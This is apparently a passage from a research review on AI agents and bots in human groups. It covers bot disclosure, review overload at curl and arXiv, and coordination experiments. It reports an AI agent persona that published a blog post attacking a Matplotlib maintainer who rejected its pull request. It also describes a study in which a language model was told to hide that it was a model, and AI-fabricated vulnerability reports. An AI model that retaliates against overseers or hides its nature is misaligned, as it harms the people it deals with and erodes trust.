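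Players also attributed the bots' high returns to people. They expected 12.8 points back from human candidates and 13.7 from bots, although bots returned 19.1. They made the most profitable choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups without bots. In a second study, players knew that some candidates could be bots but still chose bots and humans about equally often. In a longer version with 18 rounds, players without labels increasingly kept their points instead of trusting anyone with them. Hiding which candidates are bots can therefore also reduce cooperation, including with the people in the group.

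People can often tell a machine from a human more easily by its explanations than by its decisions. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 raters decisions made by people and by ChatGPT, and paid them for correct guesses about the source. The raters could tell the two apart only if they also saw written justifications.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that people can miss such clues until someone tells them to look. Participants exchanged messages with a person and with a language model that was instructed never to reveal that it was one. Some had brief doubts, usually because the model seemed to know so much. After the researchers told them that one partner was a model, 20 of 22 identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

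That test was easier than everyday life, where people aren't told that exactly one of two partners is a machine. An operator can also remove some clues by telling a model to write short messages. The best results came in hindsight, when it was too late to choose a different partner.

### Whether people are owed disclosure

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people should choose whether a machine they deal with may hide what it is, even if hiding it improves cooperation. Deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it isn't, so people would have to agree in advance on a policy that allows this deception in certain situations.

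They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing. Blind auditions serve both fairness and quality because musicians have a claim to fair treatment. Bots have no such claim, so hiding a bot's identity gains efficiency at the expense of respect for people. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he would prefer people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever someone could suffer material or psychological harm.

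The experiments support disclosure more than the 2019 result suggests. Disclosure often did only modest harm, and it did none in some settings where people could talk to the machine or learn from experience with labelled partners. Concealment led people to misjudge both machines and each other. The European Union's AI Act already requires disclosure in many cases.

A harder objection is that disclosure may hurt the person an agent represents. Someone who uses an agent to negotiate in a language they don't speak may get a worse deal because the agent discloses that it is an AI. This is a reason to check what terms such people get, but it does not justify deceiving everyone they deal with. A label also provides limited information. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it was an AI agent, but they still did not know who was responsible for it. Technical identifiers for agents address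 that separate problem.

### A public line between allowed and forbidden

People often don't need to know an actor's reasons if they share a rule for judging whether the act was allowed. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2012) argued that any order that relies on ordinary people to punish wrongdoing needs a public way to classify conduct, because people have to act together and can't do so on private judgement alone.

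Suppose a merchant cheats two customers. Joining a boycott costs a customer 1. The cheating stops only if both join, and stopping it is worth 3 to each. A customer who expects the other to join with probability q gains 3q − 1 on average by joining, so joining is worthwhile only if q is above one third. Even if both customers are certain that the merchant did wrong, the cheating will continue if each doubts that the other agrees. A public rule removes that doubt, provided that it gives everyone the same answer about whether the merchant did wrong and everyone knows that it does.

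Accuracy is therefore an incomplete standard for machines that apply rules. A language model that judges the intent of each post may make fewer mistakes than a word filter, but users may find it harder to predict which posts it will allow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Anthropic's constitution for its models. Clear rules make behaviour predictable but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgement adapts better to new situations. Courts ease this conflict by publishing their decisions and reasons and following them in later cases. A platform could do the same with its model's rulings.

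### What trivial rules reveal

Newcomers can learn what a group forbids from its published rules, but not whether anyone will enforce them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that apparently pointless rules help people find out whether enforcement is likely. They call a rule silly if breaking it causes no direct material harm, even if the rule means a lot to the group.

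Their example comes from the Awá, a people of Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows and use only dark ones, though neither practice seems to make the arrows fly better. The one man who uses bright feathers and very long arrows is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. Someone who sees how the others treat him can learn that the group reacts to rule-breaking without anyone having to suffer a theft or an assault.

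The model turns this into a simulation with the following assumptions.

1. A group has 100 members, who all know the rules. Some always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do.
2. In each interaction, one member is the possible victim and another is the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher.
3. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If it is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.
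4. Punishers pay a small cost in every interaction to show what they are.
5. Members do not know how many punishers there are. They learn from what they see and can leave for good.
6. Silly rules add interactions and do not replace important ones.

Ignoring the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Suppose 60% are, and a newcomer correctly guesses 60% but with little confidence. The simulation represents this guess as 1.2 sightings of punishers and 0.8 of non-punishers. A single bystander who does not punish lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the newcomer may leave a good group. If the newcomer instead sees ten bystanders, six of whom are punishers, the estimate stays at 7.2/12, or 60%. When nine rules in ten are silly, the newcomer can see those ten bystanders while risking only one important interaction.

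With this uncertainty and a low signalling cost, about 75% of groups in which nine in ten rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. The faster breakup was also an advantage, because people stopped relying on protection that did not exist.

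Silly rules were harmful when members already knew how many punishers there were. At a signalling cost of 0.02 per interaction, a punisher loses 0.2 over ten interactions. The one important interaction among them gains a member only about 0.1 on average, because a member is the victim half the time and then expects to gain 0.2. So the argument supports having many trivial rules only when signalling costs are low and members are uncertain how many punishers there are.

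Its weakest assumption is that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If some members scold others over clothing but ignore theft, watching them enforce the dress code gives newcomers false confidence. The model assumes this link, so it is not evidence that the link exists in real groups. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), used agents that had to learn to enforce and obey rules, and found that silly rules helped them. The idea therefore depends less on assuming that members' behaviour never changes.

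Machines could break the link. A delivery robot programmed to always queue politely may do nothing when someone robs the person in front. People who judge a place by such courtesies would overestimate how safe they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that if many self-driving cars ignored trivial road customs, drivers would have less evidence of whether others still uphold the rules. The researchers leave this question open, and the model included no machines.

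### Whether an agent can read unwritten rules

An agent that joins a group also has to work out which of the group's habits are rules. If it learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the steps that make arrows fly, it would break their rules. If it copied every step, it would waste effort and would not know which steps to skip when time was short.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models discussing difficult exam questions. Two established members followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with an invented word. A newcomer that broke the rule got only "No response." from the others, while one that followed it could read their reasoning, which improved its own answers. The researchers chose 48 such rules that a model could not already know from its training data.

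Newcomers given only a record of earlier discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. They did much better when a separate component analyzed the other members' messages and edited the newcomer's reply to fit, but success varied widely with the type of rule.

The researchers then gave individual members personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these as well, and the models that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. One model's description of the rule listed the required symbol and three irrelevant habits.

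Children copy pointless actions too, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. To test whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave group members quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Although the models knew about the limit, Gemma 4 31B, which had previously done best, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its success at following the rule. It needed to follow the rule without copying the quirk, but it often failed both to follow the rule and to answer correctly.

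The test was harsh in some ways, since the newcomer was a small model and real groups often have written rules or members who will answer a question. Stronger models have coordinated well with strangers in cooperative games, particularly when researchers gave them the group's conventions in writing. But people often enforce norms through silence and exclusion, and an agent cannot learn much from these if it does not know which of its actions caused them. A group that wants agents to follow its customs could name the broken rule whenever it turns one away. In this experiment, that would have spared the newcomer a difficult inference.

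## Volume: institutions that relied on effort to limit demand

When a group tells an agent which rule it broke, someone has to spend time on every refusal, but the agent can try again in seconds. Many institutions now face this imbalance because they relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they had to read.

The effort of preparing a submission kept numbers low and showed that the sender was serious, since few people will spend a weekend on something they expect to fail. A language model can produce a polished submission in seconds, so effort no longer limits the number of submissions, and polish no longer shows that the sender is serious. Reviewers still read at about the same speed, and they have to read more closely because careless work no longer looks careless. Agents can also strain computers, as they did at the Wikimedia Foundation, but it is easier to add servers than qualified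 reviewers.

### How a small increase becomes a long wait

Suppose a team can review an average of 100 submissions a week, and submissions arrive at random times, averaging *a* per week. If the time each review takes also varies at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(100 − *a*) weeks. The table converts this into working hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

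| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 2 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 40 hours | 99 |
| 100 or more | grows without end | grows without end |

If a team can handle 100 submissions a week, an increase from 80 to 95 adds 19% to its work but makes the average wait four times as long. Submissions arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, so the team needs spare capacity to clear each bunch. That spare capacity falls from 20 submissions a week to 5, and the team cannot use idle time from a quiet hour to clear a later bunch. An institution can therefore absorb years of growth without trouble and then slow down badly within months.

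Above 100 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing, like the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the power cut or of appeals on a moderated platform. After a year at 120 a week, a new submission would wait more than ten weeks. Near the limit, a small remedy can shorten the wait considerably. By the formula, with 95 arrivals a week, turning away five of them halves the wait, as does raising the team's capacity from 100 to 105.

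### A company that doubled its output

Real queues seldom grow forever, because reviewers start to skim or skip reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

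The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped mainly by shifting code review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough, as the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

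Quality did not visibly drop. The share of changes that were reverted did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects never lead to a revert, and some take years to show. Because output doubled, a constant share also means more reverts in total. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase in output to each developer's own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest AI caused. They regard the company as a nearly ideal setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

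A company can question its employees about their code and dismiss them, but open-source projects get much of their work from strangers, since anyone may use the code and propose changes through pull requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Human review has declined in open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories for AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. The human review rate was below 30% among the heavily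 automated group that the study calls "fleet operators".

*On Autopilot* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did.

### What a job application used to prove

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act that takes effort can reveal a hidden quality, if it takes more effort for people who lack that quality. Suppose a tailored application raises someone's chance of getting a $100 job by 5 percentage points, which makes it worth $5. A skilled programmer quickly understands the job and can write the application with $3 worth of time, while an unskilled one would need $8 worth. Only the skilled programmer sends one, so the employer can tell them apart. Once software can write the application for ten cents, both send one, and the applications no longer show the employer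 who is skilled.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used data on 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The table compares jobs posted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

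| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Applications from people never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |

The researchers had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, and they used the site's click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Better-tailored proposals had taken more time, and applicants who spent more time were more likely to complete the job.

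Afterwards, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market and estimate who gains and who loses. In the model, able workers write good proposals more easily, and employers choose by price, proposal and the worker's record on the site. They then simulated the same market with proposals that gave employers no information about ability. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognise able workers and gave more weight to price, which also hurt able workers because they tended to charge more. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers as a group were almost no worse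 off, because lower prices made up for weaker work.

These percentages come from a simulated market in which the signal has vanished completely, so they do not measure what happened to hiring after 2022. The researchers also estimated ability from people's prices and effort, assuming that everyone behaved as they do in the model. The weakening link between proposals and completed jobs is firmer evidence because it comes directly from the records. An employer who interviews candidates for a permanent post has other ways to judge them and would probably lose less.

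### A consultation with 18 million fake comments

Public consultations rely on the same signal, because a letter to a government agency shows that someone cared enough to write it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments.

In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the public comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about repealing net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to this. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had sent over 7.7 million, using software that made up names and addresses.

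US agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so a million copies of one comment should change nothing. But officials still have to find the comments that contain a new argument. Reading 22 million comments for ten seconds each would take about 61,000 hours, or 30 people working for a year. Software can help by grouping identical letters, which was fairly effective against the crude comment-writing programs of 2017, but a language model can word every letter differently.

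### Curl: from false reports to too many true ones

Curl is free software for transferring data, with billions of installations. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, and during 2025 it received a growing number of false AI-written reports. In his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined one of them. The function said to contain the flaw did not exist, and the sender's evidence of a crash was made up.

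Stenberg first tried milder remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the payments.

The false reports stopped, but people kept reporting. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, says that by April they were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. Around 15% were real vulnerabilities, as in the years before AI, and more of the others identified ordinary bugs. It is hard to know how much ending the payments contributed, because over the same months AI tools improved and curl left and then returned to HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports.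 The figures do show that people will send large numbers of reports without being paid.

True reports take more work than false ones. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, he wrote that about ten new reports had arrived every day for several days that month. Even at three hours each, assessing them would take about 30 hours of work a day. The project cannot ignore them, because leaving real flaws unfixed on the grounds that AI found them would put curl's users at risk, as Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026).

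Since 26 October, the project has therefore asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can assess them or propose a fix. Only reports of more serious flaws stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that more than 90% of reports in recent years had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports too, though some could probably find the same flaws with the same tools.

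One of the people who maintain curl had signed the project up for a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. The arrangement had an early test on 5 November, when the service sent a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). By Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November, the project had confirmed five of them as vulnerabilities, and almost all the others were ordinary bugs. Stenberg considers AI very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they endanger anyone, so people make that judgement.

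### The agent that wanted to contribute to Matplotlib

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from "MJ Rathbun", the persona of an AI agent. The pull request offered a small speed improvement. As Mossdorf reports in *WTF*, Shambaugh pointed to the agent's own website when explaining why he closed it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, complaining that nothing was wrong with the code and that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

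Even if the code was good, this complaint doesn't address why the task was available. Shambaugh's project had labelled it a "good first issue", which is how open-source projects mark easy tasks that help newcomers learn. A maintainer can often finish such a task faster than they can guide a beginner through it, but they spend the extra time because the beginner may come back and eventually review other people's work. When an agent does the task, the project gets the small improvement but loses a chance to train a person.

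It is uncertain how much the agent did by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as agents on a social network built for them. The dispute also led Ars Technica to publish, and then withdraw, an article with quotes that AI had invented.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

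Researchers post papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, before or instead of sending them to a journal. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is genuine research, a lighter check than peer review. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support requests.

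In arXiv's official announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Kat Boboris explained that there used to be a "practical limit" on how many papers a person could produce, and moderators stepped in only when someone went far beyond it. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

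Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. The increase does not prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it.

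The cap was also unlikely to reduce total submissions by much, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could have accounted for every paper that arrived in October. The rule limits how much of the moderators' time one person can use, which was the problem arXiv had described. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Judging the cap would require knowing whether those delays became shorter.

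### Whom each remedy wrongly keeps out

A fee is the most direct replacement for the effort that once limited demand. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a confirmed flaw. Someone who spends 50 cents on an AI-written report with a 1% chance of success gains $9.50 on average. If the project also takes a $20 deposit and refunds it only for confirmed flaws, that person loses $10.30 on average. A careful researcher who spends $100 worth of time and succeeds 30% of the time still gains $186 on average, down from $200.

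The result changes when the project pays nothing for reports, as is now the case with curl. A volunteer whose report has a 15% chance of being confirmed would lose $17 on average. A fee also keeps out people who can't easily afford $20 or have no easy way to pay it. Refunding the deposit for every honest report would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which reports were honest.

Caps are easy to enforce, but they keep out productive people along with careless ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv counts rejected papers towards its limit and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Counting each paper against every author would prevent this, but a student's only paper could then be turned away because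 a senior co-author had already put their name on two others.

Curl's cap may be better designed. Each contributor can have two pull requests open at a time and can send another once the project has dealt with one, so someone whose work needs little correction can submit more. arXiv's limit on papers under consideration works similarly, but its monthly limit does not.

Vouching uses another person's effort as the signal. Since January 2026, most first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address at a reputable institution was enough. The rule is hardest on people who know nobody to ask, such as an amateur with a sound result or the first researcher at a small college to work on a topic. How well it works also depends on how much reason endorsers have to refuse bad requests.

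A bad reputation deters people only if they cannot easily discard it. Curl's bans failed because banned users could open new accounts for free. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. These bans should be a stronger deterrent because researchers build careers under their own names, but experts quoted in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce them at scale.

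Institutions that favour people with a good record turn away capable newcomers, and a good record may be a weaker sign of ability than they think. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, the characteristics an employer could see, including a worker's standing on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. An employer who stopped reading proposals and relied on ratings would pass over many good newcomers and gain little.

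Programs that screen submissions can keep up with programs that write them, but screening errors matter more as volume rises. Suppose a team that can read 100 submissions a week receives 60 good ones and 90 poor ones. A program that rejects 80% of the poor ones and 5% of the good ones leaves 75, which the team can read. But it also rejects three good submissions a week, or 156 a year, that no person ever sees. These will probably include some of the most original ones, because they look least like the examples the program learned from.

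If poor submissions grow to 900 a week, which is possible when writing takes so little effort, the same program lets through 180 of them and the queue grows without end. To bring the total back to 75, the program would have to let through only 2% of the poor submissions instead of 20%, and a stricter setting usually rejects more good ones too. Senders can also run a similar program themselves and revise until their work passes. The software company in He and colleagues' study did not have this problem, because its developers had little reason to try to fool its review tools.

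### People whom effort used to exclude

Effort was never a perfectly fair test, because it favoured people with free time, confidence and good English. An institution that makes submitting difficult again will mostly bring back those advantages. Whether losing the test does harm depends on how well effort tracked quality. On Freelancer.com it tracked ability fairly closely, so able workers lost a way to show their ability. The old system gave no such benefit to a brilliant researcher who writes slowly in a second language.

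Some evidence suggests that easier drafting has let more people take part. Newcomers' share of applications on Freelancer.com rose by about two thirds after ChatGPT's release, though each application was less than half as likely to succeed, and the figures do not show whether more newcomers found work. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers, many of whom had written little code, had the largest gain in output after they started using AI. Avasthi wrote her criticism of arXiv by giving Claude a list of complaints to organise and then challenging its draft.

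When writing takes less effort, institutions may ask for more of it. In February 2026 arXiv began requiring an English version of every paper, and Physics Today (2026) reports that free translation software was the deciding factor. Under the rule, moderators don't have to judge papers in languages they cannot read. But within weeks people had posted more than 45 comments opposing it on the announcement, which arXiv's administrators called a record.

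Curl is the most encouraging example. By late November it had accepted code from more than 200 people during the year, the most in its history, and many of them had at least some help from AI. Five of the 14 people with ten or more accepted changes were newcomers, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November 2026. They found problems to work on in public reports, and volunteers now often fix bugs that someone else's AI tool found. Stenberg spends more time than before reviewing their changes, but he considers this worthwhile because it enlarges the team.

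## How machines change the way people deal with each other

AI tools changed how Daniel Stenberg dealt with curl's other contributors, even in conversations where no machine took part. Machines can have such indirect effects by changing what people expect of each other or what they gain by treating each other well. Tests that measure only how well a machine performs, or how people treat it, will miss these effects.

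### Bots that helped people out of a deadlock

A group can get stuck even if everyone wants the same result and each member makes the best choice they can see. Suppose four people stand in a row, each wearing green or orange, and all of them win once no two neighbours wear the same colour. Each person can see only their own neighbours. They are wearing green, orange, orange, green, so the two in the middle clash. If the second person changes to green, they clash with the first person instead, so they gain nothing by changing. The third person has the same problem, and the people at the ends have no clash to fix.

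The group can escape if someone makes a move that seems pointless.

1. The second person changes to green anyway. The clash is now between the first and second people.
2. The first person has only one neighbour, so they can end the clash by changing to orange.
3. The row is now orange, green, orange, green, and everyone wins.

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether bots that made some random moves could help people coordinate. They recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 games, each in a network of 20 positions. Players chose among three colours and saw only their neighbours' choices. They had five minutes, and earned more the sooner every player's colour differed from those of their neighbours.

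In 180 of the games, three bots took the place of people without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes with its neighbours, except that some bots chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones.

Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Bots in the best-connected positions that chose at random 10% of the time, or about once every 15 seconds, helped groups solve 17 of 20 games, with a median time of 103 seconds.

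The bots also changed how people played with each other. When the central bots never chose at random, people experimented less, and deadlocks, or clashes that no single player could fix, lasted longer. With 30% randomness, the bots unsettled even players at the edge of the network. With 10%, central players experimented more and those at the edge less, and deadlocks became shorter even between people with no bot as a neighbour.

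None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position did significantly better than people alone. Even if none of the nine had any real effect, there would be a roughly 13% chance that at least one would look this good. But other evidence supports the result. Among the groups without bots, those whose best-connected members made a moderate number of locally bad choices solved the most games. The bots' advantage also persisted in a further experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

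The bots helped mainly in networks with few possible solutions. There they helped as much as having the researchers fix the colours of three positions in advance to match a known solution, even though the bots knew only their neighbours' colours. But the more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. A group that chose its bots by how pleasant they were to work with might therefore remove the ones that helped.

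Bots can also change whom people deal with. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied 1,024 people in a game where contributing to the group costs the contributor. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

### Automatic braking and automatic steering

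Drivers who meet on a narrow road have to work out who gives way. If they meet often, they can take turns. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied how driver assistance affects this turn-taking. They had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. The drivers were paired for ten rounds, and in each round the two approached each other on a single road. A driver earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the far end, and leaving the road to give way cut their speed by 75%.

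Some cars stopped automatically once when they came close to an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Others automatically swerved off the road at the last moment, each to its own side. The hypothetical payoffs below show why this difference matters.

| What the drivers do | Without automatic steering | With automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0 each (they crash) | 7 each (both cars swerve late) |
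| One goes straight, the other gives way | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Both give way | 6 each | 6 each |

Without automatic steering, a driver who expects the other to go straight should give way, because giving way scores 6 points and going straight scores 0. Two drivers who take turns average 8. With automatic steering, going straight scores higher whatever the other driver does, so both go straight and get 7. Shirado and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. But whether the drivers do worse than by taking turns depends on how many points an automatic swerve takes away. If it took away only 1 point instead of 3, both would get 9 by going straight, more than they could average by taking turns.

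Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two preset messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers began taking turns when one of them gave way early and slowly enough for the other to notice and use the road. Automatic braking gave them time to do this but left the decision to them. In rounds without messages, it raised the share in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Its effect on turn-taking itself was too small to distinguish from chance.

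With automatic steering, people drove faster towards each other and usually left the swerve to the car. In 4.7% of rounds, only one driver gave way, often too late for the other to benefit. People also sent fewer messages. Drivers without assistance sent at least one message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those with automatic steering, whose cars had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

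Drivers with automatic steering still reached the end 2.5 seconds sooner than unassisted drivers, earned 12.5 cents more per round and collided less often. They also earned more than the pairs in other groups who successfully took turns. The drivers had lost a habit they no longer needed, so this part of the experiment does not show a coordination failure.

The cars with both kinds of assistance are a better example of failure. They stopped, slowed down and only then swerved, so driving straight at each other left drivers worse off than giving way. Drivers would have done best by taking turns, but they rarely did, even when they could send messages. Because the automatic steering had removed the danger of a crash, they were no longer under pressure to reach an understanding.

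Another 30 pairs gained or lost automatic steering halfway through. Those who gained it changed their driving at once. Those who lost it did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds than expected with the steering still on. Only 15 pairs lost it, so the experiment could have missed a partial recovery. It also can't show how long the effect lasts.

Shirado and colleagues describe the lower earnings of unassisted drivers as a 14.7% "surcharge" for the opportunity to take turns. But the researchers assigned people to their cars, so nobody chose to earn less for that opportunity. The survey after the game is better evidence that people value such courtesies, because drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings.

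### Trading with a machine that may not be there

People may also trade differently with each other because they expect a machine to join in. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) isolated this effect in *Bubbles in hybrid markets* by changing only what people expected.

In the market described in Farjam and Kirchkamp's 2015 working paper of the same title, six people traded an asset that paid a random dividend, 24 units on average, in each of 15 rounds and was worth nothing afterwards. With five rounds left, it was therefore worth 120. Someone who paid 200 for it then could expect to lose 80 unless another trader would pay more. In such markets, prices typically rise far above the asset's value and then collapse, even though everyone can work out what it is worth.

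The researchers told 72 people they would trade only with other people. They told another 72 that an algorithm might be taking part, although none was. A third group traded in markets that did include an algorithm, which made the message to the second group truthful. Everyone had first seen a diagram of the words earlier participants used to describe how an algorithm would trade.

Prices stayed clearly closer to the asset's value when people thought an algorithm might be present. By the end, only 13 of the 72 people in that group still believed that one had taken part, so a weak suspicion may be enough. Farjam and Kirchkamp speculated that people might get less excited when they think they are trading with a machine, or might expect it to trade sensibly and so doubt that they could resell an overpriced asset. An earlier experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan makes the second explanation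 more plausible, because bubbles were smaller when people were reminded that the other traders had also had to answer questions about how the market worked.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the effect. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) report in *Humans in charge of trading robots* that two other teams told participants algorithms might be present and found no change in price accuracy. In their own experiment, participants could run simple trading programs and knew that others could too. Bubbles were as large and frequent as in markets where everyone traded by hand, and early rounds had more sudden crashes and price jumps. Because the programs actually traded, the experiment does not isolate the effect of expecting them, and only four sessions used manual trading alone.

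The different results could reflect different beliefs about what an algorithm does. Farjam and Kirchkamp gave all their participants the same description of one, while people in other experiments may have imagined anything from an algorithm that calculates perfectly to one that speculates recklessly. Farjam and Kirchkamp's suggestion that regulators could reduce bubbles by reminding people about algorithms therefore needs stronger evidence. Attention to machines can also raise prices. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an online cryptocurrency marketplace where people bought more after they saw a bot buy.

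### When machines take volunteers' tasks

Citizen-science projects ask volunteers to do research tasks such as identifying animals in photographs. On Zooniverse, a site that hosts many of these projects, volunteers and software together found likely supernovae more effectively than either did alone. But Tsvetkova and colleagues report that this combination made volunteers less likely to stay.

Part of the evidence comes from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers classify photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. Waving grass can set off the cameras, so many pictures contain no animals. Removing these pictures could save volunteers time, but Zooniverse's *no animals present* (2016) reports that the project's team noticed that volunteers who saw fewer empty pictures also classified fewer pictures in total.

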